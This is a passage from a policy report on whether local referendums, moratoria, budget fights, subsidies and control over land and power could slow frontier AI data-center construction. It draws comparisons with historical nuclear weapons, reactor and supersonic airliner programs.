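Two more towns will vote in December. Hollis will decide on December 8 whether to stop new and expanded data centers for 180 days. On November 4 its select board, which runs the town, tightened the proposal by lowering the size threshold from 25,000 square feet to 2,500. Mandan, North Dakota, will vote on December 15 on banning data centers of 25 megawatts or more. More than 700 residents signed a petition for the ban after Stark Power proposed a $3.4 billion project, according to Bismarck Source's *Mandan Voters Decide on Proposed Data Center Ban* (2026).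 Stark Power has not started building and still needs the city's approval, so a yes vote could stop the project before much money is at stake.

### How far a town's vote can reach

The United States has no national referendum, and a town's vote binds only that town. The country has about 35,000 cities, towns and townships, so only about one in 700 can have voted on data centers this year. Those that voted were also not typical. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney 2026) found that citizens initiated more than half of the November measures, so many of the votes took place where opponents had already organized. A town that welcomes a data center has little reason to hold a vote. The 77 percent vote against data centers in these contests therefore probably overstates opposition nationwide.

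Mahoney also writes that voters everywhere except Harwood either banned construction or halted all planned facilities. That overstates the results, because some measures were advisory and others only added a step to the approval process.

Opponents who want a vote don't always get one. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled in March that residents could not hold a referendum on tax incentives for a data center. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. The council in Mason, Michigan, repealed its data center ordinance before opponents, who considered it too weak, could put it to a vote. The mayor, Russell Whipple, pointed out that the council could pass it again at the next meeting. Ballotpedia describes a petition in Joplin, Missouri, that had about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures it needed.

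Statewide votes would cover far more land than local ones. Citizens can propose ballot measures in 23 states, according to MultiState, a government relations firm. But by August 2026 sponsors had introduced only two statewide measures on data centers, Ballotpedia News (2026) reported. One was an Ohio constitutional amendment to ban new data centers above 25 megawatts. Its sponsors had until July 1 to collect 413,487 valid signatures. Trapnell's survey of the November results includes only local measures.

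An amendment like that might well pass in Ohio. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centers in the state, which already has more than 200. But developers would still have 49 other states to build in. MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* argues that successful restrictions could substantially affect AI capacity. For that to happen, voters would have to close off good sites faster than developers can find new ones, and restrictions in a few dozen towns probably wouldn't be enough.

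### Power bills or advanced AI?

Most of the recorded complaints are about living near a data center. Residents at an information meeting in Mandan raised infrastructure costs, constant noise and the closeness of schools (Achterling 2026, *Residents voice concerns over Mandan data center during town hall*). People in Harwood worried about water, air quality, traffic and losing their town's character. Jamil Davis, who organizes Black voters in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people he visits nearly always bring up utility bills and data centers. Black residents of Memphis, Tennessee, had campaigned against pollution from Elon Musk's xAI data center before the national backlash began. Hardly anyone in these accounts mentions the risk that AI might become too capable to control.

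The polls on data centers also don't show why people object. The 7 in 10 Americans who opposed a local data center in Gallup's poll may not mind one somewhere else. The Ohio poll is stronger evidence of general opposition because it covered the whole state, but people might want a temporary ban only until electricity prices settle, or until AI is safe. It would help to ask people whether they would still object if their bills did not rise.

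Americans support slower AI development when pollsters ask about it directly. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology think tank, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. But people can want safety rules without wanting development to end. The question also did not measure how much respondents cared, and someone who prefers slower AI can still vote mainly on the price of electricity.

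Companies could probably satisfy many of the people who object to data centers' local effects. One percent of the Mandan project's budget would be $34 million, or about $1,400 for each of the city's roughly 24,000 residents. Developers can also pay for grid upgrades, as the largest companies promised President Trump in March, and use quieter cooling equipment. Congressional Republicans tried to address complaints about electricity bills with the Ratepayer Protection Act. It would have kept households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centers need, but it failed to pass, Newsweek reported.

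But solving one problem can create another. Stark Power plans to build its own gas-fired power plant in Mandan, which should take some pressure off the grid but would put the plant near people already worried about noise. Money also does little for residents who feel nobody consulted them. Mike Swartz, who campaigned for the Harwood measure, said the speed of the Applied Digital project had "blindsided" people. A large payment offered late might only make them more suspicious.

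People who fear advanced AI itself would not accept such a payment, because the danger they worry about doesn't depend on where the computers are. They can gain a lot in the short run by campaigning alongside neighbors who are angry about their bills, since a lost vote blocks a data center whatever the voters' reasons. But they would probably lose many of these allies if the companies started paying the full cost of the electricity they use.

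### Voting on the models themselves

Citizens can also propose measures about AI models. In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, agreed to back a joint California initiative to protect children who use chatbots. Such rules would affect how companies offer their products but leave them free to train more capable models.

A state initiative could in principle go much further and forbid companies to train models above a certain size. California would be the obvious place to try, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there. The initiative would need only a simple majority, and the governor could not veto it. The legislature also can't change a law that California voters have passed unless the law allows it or the voters agree. The companies would therefore have to win a vote to resume training. They might train their models in other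 states instead, so the ban would have to cover what they do outside California, which would invite a legal challenge in federal court.

The Swiss could vote on a nationwide ban, though an initiative now needs 100,000 signatures and the double majority. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in Zurich, but a Swiss ban would do little to stop companies that train their largest models elsewhere.

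The companies could also outspend their opponents or propose initiatives of their own. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other companies spent about $200 million on a California initiative that exempted them from treating their drivers as employees, and it passed with almost 59 percent of the vote. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together now spend that much on capital investment about every two hours.

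## Could fights over public money stop it?

Governments paid for bomb programs out of limited budgets, which left less money for everyone else who wanted a share. A general who wanted tanks, or a treasurer who wanted lower spending, could oppose a bomb program without having any opinion on nuclear weapons. These opponents had an advantage over campaigners because they already worked inside the government and could see what the project would cost. They fought over the money in parliament in Switzerland, in the cabinet in Australia and among the armed services in Sweden.

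### The Mirage affair

In June 1961 the Swiss parliament approved 871 million francs, nearly all of it for 100 French-designed Mirage fighters. The Mirage was also the aircraft most likely to carry an atomic bomb if Switzerland built one. Etienne Primault, the air force commander, had said in 1957 that an aircraft like it could carry such bombs as far as Moscow.

On April 24, 1964, the Swiss government asked parliament for another 576 million francs for Mirage fighter jets. The Swiss Federal Archives' *Tücken einer Flugzeugbeschaffung* recounts that members felt duped and wanted to know what had gone wrong before they voted on the money. The National Council backed an inquiry by 156 votes to 3, according to the parliamentary debates in *Kampfflugzeuge Mirage. Zusatzkredit (Abklärung)* (1964). The inquiry was the first of its kind in modern Swiss history.

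Thirty-two members questioned 51 people over the summer and published their findings in September in the Swiss Parliament's *Bericht der vom Nationalrat und vom Ständerat eingesetzten Kommissionen* (1964). They traced the overrun to July 1961, a month after the original vote. The officials buying the aircraft already knew that the American electronics they preferred would add 43 to 48 million francs, and within days they estimated the whole overrun at 85 million. Paul Chaudet, the military minister, knew at least the first figure. He told the officials to sign the contracts and did not inform the rest of the government.

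The Swiss also wanted a stronger airframe, a reconnaissance version, and modifications so that the aircraft could operate from mountain caverns. Parliament had approved the purchase of a proven fighter, but with these changes it was now paying to develop a new one.

The inquiry then examined which parts of the military would lose money if parliament covered the Mirage overrun. The military's draft plan for 1965 to 1969 left about 1.6 billion francs for new equipment, of which the air force and air defense could have at most 750 million. The overrun would take 476 million of that share. The members pointed out that the army could equip two heavy anti-aircraft regiments for about 100 million francs. They concluded that buying all 100 aircraft would exceed the budget unless the other branches gave up money, and that this would be irresponsible.

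They also found that cutting a project late saves surprisingly little:

| Mirages bought | Estimated total cost |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1,500–1,700 million francs |
| 70 | 1,390–1,540 million francs |
| 50 | 1,300–1,400 million francs |
| 30 | 1,190–1,240 million francs |

Halving the order would have saved less than a fifth of the cost, and canceling it would have wasted hundreds of millions of francs. So Switzerland bought 57 Mirages instead of 100. Primault was suspended. Jakob Annasohn, the chief of the general staff, left soon after, and Chaudet resigned in November 1966 under pressure from his own party.

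The affair came at a bad time for supporters of the bomb. Stussi-Lauterburg notes that Annasohn had requested 20 million francs for nuclear research on the same day that the government asked for the extra Mirage money. Ten days later, planners wrote down a first requirement of 50 bombs for the Mirage to carry. The bomb's supporters couldn't easily hide the cost, because the government had accepted in 1958 that money for nuclear weapons must appear separately in the budget. Parliament would have had to approve the money openly, just after learning that the same officers had misled it.

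The Mirage affair probably ended any chance of a larger Swiss nuclear weapons program by discrediting the people who wanted one. The Swiss National Museum's *The Swiss atomic bomb* comes close to saying that the affair ended the bomb project altogether, but the government had been turning down the generals' nuclear proposals since 1960, and the small remaining program lasted until 1988. The affair also shows a weakness in parliament's control of the budget. The overrun grew for almost three years before members could act on it, because the military department only had to return to parliament when the original money was running out.

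### The Treasury and the reactor at Jervis Bay

Australia's fight took place mostly inside the cabinet. The government turned down a power reactor in 1966, when the Prime Minister's Department opposed it, most likely with the Treasury's support, according to Walsh. John Gorton revived the idea as prime minister, and his cabinet approved a 500-megawatt reactor at Jervis Bay costing $131.3 million.

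William McMahon, then Treasurer, warned that the federal government stood to lose about $100 million on the power station, according to cabinet papers reported by the Melbourne newspaper The Age. Ministers also worried that a federal power station might look like an attempt to take over the states' job of supplying Australia's electricity.

In March 1971 McMahon replaced Gorton. The new government delayed the reactor for a year while the Treasury made the first full comparison of costs, which found nuclear power far more expensive than coal (Australian Energy Council, 2023). McMahon then shelved the project. Urwin (2025), in *Nuclear Australia*, adds that the economy was under strain by then, which probably made the reactor harder to justify.

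Maurice Timbs, the atomic energy commissioner who had objected to Philip Baxter's choice of reactor, gave a different account. He said that Baxter had been steering the contract towards a British bidder, and that the government ordered the delay after Timbs exposed this to the other commissioners and the minister. His account survives in *Record by Cumes of conversation with Timbs*, a note by an Australian official. Timbs had some reason to exaggerate his part, but both accounts could be true. A scandal over the bids would have given McMahon a good excuse to reconsider a project he already thought wasteful.

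The reactor's supporters had also made their case harder to win. The Lowy Institute quotes Gorton admitting in 1999 that the reactor could, "if you decided later on, make an atomic bomb". He and his allies played this down at the time because they were a minority in the cabinet. They therefore had to defend Jervis Bay as a source of electricity, which let the Treasury compare it with a coal plant. A government that openly wanted a bomb might have accepted the extra cost.

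Gorton's cabinet approved the reactor despite the Treasury's objections. The objections prevailed after the minister who had raised them became prime minister. A finance ministry can make good arguments against a project, but someone with the authority to stop it has to act on them.

### Sweden's new fighter

Sweden's military was divided. Jonter explains that the army and navy expected the air force to get most of the money for nuclear weapons and feared losing out in later budgets. The air force also had doubts, because it was developing an expensive new fighter, the future Saab 37 Viggen, and a bomb program might have forced it to buy fewer of them or none.

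The services had good reason to distrust the military's own 1962 estimate, which put the bomb at about 5 percent of the defense budget and concluded that other weapons would hardly suffer. The Swiss Mirage program went over budget by about two-thirds within three years, even though Switzerland was buying an aircraft that already existed, whereas nobody in Sweden had ever built a nuclear bomb. Even 5 percent would have hurt if most of it came out of one service's plans for new equipment.

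Australia's service chiefs, by contrast, all argued in early 1958 that the country should seek nuclear weapons. They hoped to buy finished bombs from Britain, and perhaps agreed so easily because nobody had yet asked them to give anything up.

In 1954 the Swedish Supreme Commander publicly demanded the bomb. By 1965 his successor was calling it a matter for politicians and asking only for money to continue research. American strategy and Swedish public opinion had also changed, so rivalry within the military doesn't fully explain the shift. But the rivalry spared the government a confrontation, because refusing the bomb to a united military in the middle of the Cold War would have been much riskier than refusing it to one that wanted to spend money on other things.

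### The airliner that Congress stopped

The American supersonic airliner is a closer comparison with AI, because private companies were to build and sell it for profit. Britain and France had agreed to develop the Concorde, and in June 1963 President John F. Kennedy committed the United States to a faster aircraft. Boeing designed the airframe and General Electric (GE) the engines. The government paid 90 percent of the cost, according to *The Greatest Program That Never Was* (2019), GE's own history by Rick Kennedy.

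The American supersonic transport looked like a poor investment. The research institute that supplied the government's market estimates had concluded that there was no economic case for it. *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter in a 1974 book by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, describes how the project then got worse. Boeing's first design was too heavy, so the aircraft grew to more than twice the planned maximum weight, and its sonic boom became louder than a level the original proposal had compared to a nearby explosion. In 1969 two government reviews strongly opposed the project. President Richard Nixon went ahead anyway, saying that the United States had to keep its lead in air transport.

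Congress had approved money for the supersonic airliner by wide margins for years. The program's main supporters in the Senate, Warren Magnuson and Henry Jackson, represented Boeing's home state and ran committees, which let them reward or punish other senators. Then the opposition grew. William Shurcliff, a physicist working in his spare time, built a national campaign against the sonic boom. Environmental groups made the airliner an issue in the 1970 elections, and several prominent economists who agreed on little else publicly opposed it.

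Opponents also attacked the airliner's finances. The Department of Transportation sent members of Congress a map of how much subcontracting money each state could expect. George Eads, a young economist at Princeton, drew another showing that nearly every state would pay more in taxes than it got back. This was the same as the Swiss argument about anti-aircraft regiments, but addressed to taxpayers. Primack and von Hippel conclude that noise and pollution brought the airliner national attention, but that Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had better uses for the money.

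The Senate voted against funding for the airliner in December 1970, and again by 51 to 46 in March 1971, a week after a narrow defeat in the House. That ended the program. The House voted 201 to 195 to revive it on May 12, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 51*, but the Senate refused a week later by 58 to 37, according to The Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971). The airliner's opponents needed to win in only one chamber, because funding required the approval of both.

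The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST* reported that the White House had hinted it might look for private investors instead. But GE wanted the government to pay the full cost of any new attempt, and no American company built a supersonic airliner with its own money. The Concorde entered service in 1976 because the British and French governments kept paying for it.

Congress could stop the airliner even though it was privately owned, because the companies would not build it without public money. Whether Congress could stop AI the same way depends on how much AI companies rely on public money.

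### What would be left without public money?

Nobody publishes a total for public financial support of frontier AI in the United States, but a rough estimate is possible. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest at least $720 billion in 2026. If all four divide their spending as Google does, about 65 percent of that, or $468 billion, would go to servers and other equipment.

Most states with many data centers exempt this equipment from sales tax. In Virginia, which has the most data centers of any state, the exemption saved owners $928 million in fiscal year 2023, according to the state legislature's audit commission. On the generous assumption that all $468 billion is spent in the United States and escapes a 6 percent tax, the exemptions would be worth about $28 billion a year.

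A federal tax law of July 2025 also lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the first year instead of over about six years. The total deduction is the same, but companies get the tax savings sooner. At 7 percent interest, that is worth a little over $2 on every $100 of equipment, or about $11 billion in total.

| Public support | Generous estimate | What happens if legislators do nothing |
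|---|---|---|
| State sales tax exemptions | $28 billion a year | usually continues |
| Faster federal tax deductions | $11 billion a year | continues |
| Federal civilian AI research | about $3 billion a year | stops when the money runs out |
| Military contracts with four frontier developers | $0.8 billion in total | stops when the money runs out |

That comes to about $43 billion, or 6 percent of what the four companies planned to invest. The true share is probably lower, since some of the equipment is abroad and some has nothing to do with AI. But the estimate leaves out local property tax breaks, help with power plants and chip factories, and the government's ordinary purchases of cloud computing. Even if this omitted support were as large as everything in the table, the companies would still pay for nearly nine-tenths of their investment themselves. Their spending has been growing by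 84 percent a year, and at that rate they would make up a 6 percent cut in about five weeks.

Losing the faster deductions would hurt more at first. A company could deduct only about $20 of every $100 it spent in the first year, which would raise that year's tax bill by up to $17. It would get this money back later. But several of these companies already spend more than they take in, so they might have to borrow more or build more slowly for a while.

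The larger subsidies are also the hardest to stop. Congress has to vote for research money repeatedly, as it did for the airliner, but a tax break stays in the law until it expires or legislators repeal it. A divided legislature therefore leaves it in place. Virginia's exemption runs until 2035, and the biggest investors can keep it until 2050. If Virginia did repeal it, many developers would probably build elsewhere rather than cancel their data centers. The same audit commission estimated in 2019 that 90 percent of the investment receiving the exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. Whether that is a good reason to keep the tax break or end it depends on whether a state wants data centers.

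For decades, federal agencies paid for university research on neural networks and computer chips, and legislators can't take back what the researchers learned.

This could change if private investors lost confidence. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might provide a "backstop" for the borrowing that pays for AI chips. She soon said that OpenAI was not seeking one, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. But if AI companies one day needed public loans or guarantees to meet their enormous spending commitments, they would be in Boeing's position. If Congress had to approve the help, opponents could block it in one chamber and would not need to pass a law over the president's veto. By then, though, investors would already have done most of the damage by pulling back, and Congress would be deciding whether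 to repair it.

### Would generals oppose AI?

The Swedish armed services turned against the bomb because each expected to pay for it. American officers have little such reason to oppose frontier models, because private companies pay for the development and the military buys access to the models. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Together, the contracts were worth less than a tenth of one percent of the roughly $1 trillion the administration wanted for defense the following year.

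The services are more likely to fight over the weapons that use AI. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal year 2026, much of it for drones and uncrewed vehicles. That money could have bought crewed aircraft or ships, and officers who have spent their careers in those have some reason to resist. If they won, the military would adopt AI more slowly. But AI developers would lose little, because they have plenty of other customers, unlike the Swedish bomb program, whose only customer was the armed forces.

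The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 was over terms of use, and neither side wanted less AI. Anthropic was willing to keep supplying the military as long as it could rule out two uses. Officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry, to make Anthropic provide its models on the government's terms. President Trump later told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and that night OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

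Losing the $200 million contract could not have hurt Anthropic much, because at its third-quarter rate the company took in that much revenue in a little more than a day. The "supply-chain risk" label is more serious, because it can keep defense contractors from using Claude in their military work. But when one developer lost the government's business, a competitor picked it up. The military's money gives it some influence over how companies let it use their models, and so far it has used that influence to demand fewer restrictions.

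Officers might also oppose a model because they find it unreliable or worry that a company could switch it off during a war. Those are reasons to buy a different model or build one for the military, which would mean more development.

### Public AI programs in other countries

Budget fights matter more outside the United States, where governments often pay for AI because private investors have put in much less. These government-funded programs are the closest modern match to the nuclear cases.

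| Place | Public plan | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 10 trillion yen for chips and AI by fiscal year 2030 | $65 billion |
| European Union | a 20 billion euro fund for very large AI data centers, with private partners | $23 billion |
| South Korea | 10.1 trillion won proposed for AI in the 2026 budget | $7 billion |
| Canada | 2 billion Canadian dollars for AI computing, announced in 2024 | $1.5 billion |
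| India | 104 billion rupees over five years, approved in 2024 | $1.3 billion |

The amounts are not strictly comparable, because much of Japan's money is for manufacturing chips and the European fund is meant to attract private investment as well as spend public money. Still, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together invest more in a day, about $2 billion, than Canada or India set aside for several years.

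A dispute over funding has already interrupted Britain's plans for public computing. The Conservative government promised £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh and another £500 million for AI research computing. Labour won the July 2024 election and shelved both within a month, saying the Conservatives had never set the money aside. The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building for the supercomputer. In June 2025 the Labour government revived the supercomputer with up to £750 million in funding.

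A new government with a tight budget could therefore stop a public AI project almost at once, without a public campaign. But the cut lasted only ten months, and it did not affect Google DeepMind, Britain's best-known frontier developer, which gets its computers from its American parent company.

India's February 2026 budget gave the national AI program 10 billion rupees for the coming year, half of what the previous budget had set aside, after the program had spent much less than planned. The cut looks more like a finance ministry taking back unused money than opposition to AI.

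Switzerland has gone furthest in building a language model with public money and public institutions, which is how it once planned to build a nuclear bomb. In September 2025 its two federal universities of technology and the national supercomputing center released Apertus. The largest version has 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and its makers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text. Training takes about six computing operations per parameter per token, or about 6 × 10²⁴ in all. The FRONTIER Act in Congress would cover only developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations, about sixteen times as many. The Swiss parliament could end this work by refusing to pay for the next version, and Swiss companies and government offices could keep using American models.

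## Could states, towns and utilities withhold land and power?

A new data center needs land, permits and a grid connection, so opponents benefit when officials fail to act, as happened in Sweden.

Unlike the Swedish military, which had nobody else to ask once the government refused, a data center developer turned down by one county can apply to another. Because the developer needs approval in only a few places, opponents have to win nearly everywhere.

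### Who has to agree

A developer usually starts by finding land and asking the town or county to rezone it or grant a special permit. The state's environmental agency then has to approve the exhaust from backup generators, and often the use of water. The local utility has to connect the site to the grid. A one-gigawatt site uses as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, so the utility may also need new power lines and power plants, which the state's utility commission has to approve.

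| Approval | Who can refuse | What the developer can try next |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | town council or county board | another town, land already zoned for industry, or a lawsuit |
| Environmental and water permits | state agency, local water utility | different generators or cooling |
| Grid connection | utility, grid operator | its own power plant |
| New power lines and plants | state utility commission | a site near existing ones |

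Opponents start from a weaker position than this table suggests, because some zoning codes allow data centers "by right", meaning that a developer with suitable land needs no vote. Opponents in such places have to get the rules changed before officials can refuse a project. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centers, allowed them by right until March 2025.

Utilities rarely refuse outright either, because a utility with a local monopoly generally has a legal duty to serve customers in its area. But it can demand payment in advance or take years to study a request. In 2023 the utility AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data centers in central Ohio. Regulators let it resume in July 2025 on condition that large new data centers pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, whether or not they use it. Requests then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13.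 Many of the projects that dropped out had probably never been serious, so claims about how many gigawatts of data centers have been stopped may overstate the effect.

### How American utilities stopped ordering reactors

Civil nuclear power in the United States is the closest precedent. It was a commercial technology built mostly by private utilities, which needed approval at almost every step. Utilities ordered dozens of reactors a year in the early 1970s, but they placed their last orders of that era in 1978 and eventually canceled every reactor ordered after 1974.

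Lawsuits slowed the licensing of nuclear plants. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had to properly examine each plant's environmental effects, and the commission issued almost no licenses for about 18 months while it rewrote its procedures. Delay was expensive because utilities built reactors with borrowed money. At 12 percent interest, a three-year delay adds 40 percent to the cost of work already paid for. New safety rules also forced utilities to redesign plants during construction. The Congressional Budget Office later calculated that reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost on average about three times their original estimates.

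State regulators limit what utilities can charge, and in the 1980s many refused to let them recover billions of dollars they had spent on reactors. New Hampshire had already barred utilities in 1979 from charging customers for plants still under construction. Public Service Company of New Hampshire, the main owner of the Seabrook plant, went bankrupt in January 1988, with one reactor finished but not yet licensed to run.

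The Shoreham plant on Long Island fared even worse. The utility had expected to spend less than $100 million and spent more than $5 billion. Federal rules required an evacuation plan. They weren't written to give local governments a veto, but Suffolk County used them that way. In 1983 it declared that no plan could work and refused to take part in one, and Governor Mario Cuomo supported it. The utility finally agreed to sell the finished plant to the state for one dollar, and the state dismantled it.

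The federal government later weakened that veto. Massachusetts had tried the same tactic against the Seabrook plant, just over the state line. In November 1988 President Ronald Reagan ordered federal agencies to help with evacuation planning where states refused, and Seabrook opened in 1990.

### California's moratorium

In 1976 California's legislature barred new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of high-level nuclear waste permanently. The legislature acted days before voters rejected a stricter initiative. San Diego's electricity company dropped its planned Sundesert plant in 1978 after failing to get an exemption. The law did not apply to the Diablo Canyon plant, which was already under construction. That plant opened in the mid-1980s and still runs.

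Pacific Gas and Electric and another utility challenged the law, arguing that only the federal government could regulate nuclear power. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled for California. The justices agreed that nuclear safety was a federal matter, so a state could not ban reactors on safety grounds. But states had always decided whether new power plants were needed and worth the cost. California had argued that a plant with nowhere to put its waste might have to shut down, which would be an economic problem. The Court accepted that explanation without investigating the legislators' real motives, and said Congress had left states enough authority for nuclear power to be "slowed or even stopped for economic reasons."

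This suggests that a state refusing data centers will probably be safer in court if it cites electricity costs rather than fear of AI, especially if Congress ever reserves AI safety for the federal government. A moratorium tied to a condition can also last far longer than one with an end date. California's has lasted fifty years without renewal because the United States still has no permanent disposal site for spent nuclear fuel.

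### Vetoes or falling demand?

In a 1995 book chapter, Cohen, McCubbins and Rosenbluth compared nuclear power in the United States and Japan. An unnamed graduate student outlined the chapter in Wikisum's *Cohen, McCubbins, and Rosenbluth*. Economists had attributed the decline of American nuclear power to high construction costs. Cohen, McCubbins and Rosenbluth argued that construction cost so much because too many people had to agree. American utilities needed approval from many federal and state officials who answered to different voters, and each approval meant more studies and reports. Japan, by this account, had a single veto player, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party.

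The number of veto players also affected risk. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party could credibly promise not to change course when a reactor was nearly finished, but no American official could, because a court or utility commission might still say no. Japanese regulators let utilities charge customers during construction, while many American states limited or forbade this. Electoral competition had led those states to give consumer and environmental groups a say in setting rates. According to the chapter, side payments were also likely to be less common in the United States, since paying off one opponent achieves little when many others can still refuse.

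Hymans counted more veto players in Japan, but they all wanted reactors at the time, so the two accounts agree on what happened. The veto players' preferences also explain the American case better than their number does. Most of the American veto points already existed in the 1960s, when utilities were eagerly ordering reactors. Later, people who disliked reactors, or disliked paying for them, began to use those veto points.

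Slower growth in demand is the main rival explanation for the nuclear cancellations, and a strong one. Before 1973 American electricity use grew by about 7 percent a year, which doubles it in ten years. Afterwards it grew by about 2.5 percent a year, which adds only 28 percent in ten years. A utility that had planned for the old rate would need less than a third of the new plants it had expected. Utilities also canceled many coal plants, which were not subject to nuclear regulation.

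But lower demand would explain fewer new reactors better than it explains none. Utilities kept opening coal plants in the 1980s, so they still wanted some new capacity but had decided not to get it from reactors. State bans can't explain most of that decision, because utilities also stopped ordering reactors in states without bans. Most likely, lower demand removed the need for most reactors, while delays, cost overruns and hostile rate regulators made the rest look like bad investments.

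Even so, nuclear power kept growing for years after the orders stopped. American reactors generated more than twice as much electricity in 1990 as in 1978, because utilities finished many of the plants they had already begun.

AI developers are in a stronger position than those utilities in several ways. Demand for compute is rising quickly, whereas weak demand for electricity was the most powerful cause of the nuclear decline. Developers can train a model in Texas and serve customers anywhere, but a Long Island utility had to build its reactor close enough to supply Long Island. Developers also don't need a commission to approve their prices, as the utilities did.

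Regulators can raise the price of electricity, but doubling it would raise the yearly cost of an AI data center by only about a tenth. A gigawatt used all year at $70 per megawatt-hour costs about $600 million. A one-gigawatt AI data center costs very roughly $50 billion to build and equip. If that cost divides between computers and buildings as Google's does, and the computers last six years and the buildings about twenty, it comes to more than $6 billion a year.

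### The moratoria of 2026

Local governments have used moratoria most. By late July 2026, at least 100 localities had approved one and at least 15 states had considered doing so, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by August at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction. Some elected officials voted for a pause before any developer had approached their area.

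Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists several local moratoria on data centers. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, adopted one for 18 months. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted one for six months after developers approached neighboring communities. Independence County, Arkansas, worried about its water supply, barred data centers through 2031. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota. It makes sense for opponents to act early, before landowners and construction unions are counting on the money. But a moratorium adopted that early may not have stopped any project.

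Loudoun County matters more to the industry. Its board voted in September to pause new applications, according to a headline on the trade site DCD's page *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

States have found it harder to act, at least through their legislatures:

| State | Proposed or ordered pause | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | data centers of 20 megawatts or more, until November 2027 | legislature passed it, governor vetoed it |
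| New York | state environmental permits for those of 50 megawatts or more, for up to a year | governor ordered it in July |
| Texas | grid connections, until an audit of planned data centers | governor ordered it in August |
| Vermont | new data centers, until July 2030 | had not passed by July |
| Oklahoma | new data centers, until 2029 | had not passed by July |
| Virginia | new applications, until July 2028 at the latest | had not passed by July |
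| Georgia | new data centers, for one year | had not passed by July |

Maine nearly enacted a pause on data centers. Both chambers passed the bill, and Governor Janet Mills said a pause would be "appropriate", but she vetoed the bill in April because it had no exemption for a project in Jay, a town that had struggled since its mill closed. Urwin (2026), in *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*, quotes her as saying she "would have signed this bill" with that exemption. A single popular project was therefore enough to defeat a pause that the legislature and the governor otherwise supported. Maine did end its tax incentives for data centers and set up an advisory council, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026).

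New York's legislature passed a 12-month freeze on data center permits in June, according to *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium* (Dalban, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul's office said the bill was complex and needed more work. On July 14 she instead ordered her own pause, the first statewide moratorium in the country, according to ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026). Large projects totaling more than 12 gigawatts, including data centers, were seeking grid connections in the state. But New York had not attracted the very largest data centers, so its moratorium affected the industry less than one in Texas or Virginia would. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reported that a stricter regulatory bill was on its way to Hochul in early December.

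Texas matters much more. On August 3 Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, told the state's utility commission and its grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every planned data center seeking a connection before letting any more proceed. KSL's *Texas governor orders pause on new data center approvals pending audit* reports that ERCOT was reviewing requests for about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the Texas grid's record demand, and that data centers accounted for about 90 percent of that. The pause could delay about 300 large data centers but left out many others, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). State environmental regulators had also stopped reviewing data center permits. *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (Rains, 2026) reports that they had resumed by November 18, while ERCOT aimed to finish its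 audit by December.

Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, has also asked her state's environmental regulator to pause permits (DCD, *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*). In all three states the governor acted through agencies instead of waiting for a new law. That requires fewer people to agree, which is probably why it worked where bills failed. Agency action is also easier to undo, as happened in Texas within four months. Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, may want a longer pause when she takes office in January, but she will inherit commissioners Abbott appointed to fixed terms.

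Ten states, including Georgia, elect their utility commissions. In November 2025 two Democrats, Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard, defeated Republican members of Georgia's five-seat commission after campaigning on rising electricity bills. Each won more than 60 percent of the vote. That December, before they took office, the commission unanimously approved almost 10 gigawatts of new generating capacity for Georgia Power, mostly to serve data centers. Newly elected commissioners can refuse later requests more easily than they can cancel power plants already approved.

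### What happens to a blocked project?

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, publishes the most widely quoted count of projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed.

| Period | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | – | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | at least 75 | about $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

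The first-quarter figures come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), the second-quarter figures from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*, and the 2025 total from The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026). The projects affected in the second quarter amounted to more than half of the large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter. It also counted 843 opposition groups, in every state except Hawaii.

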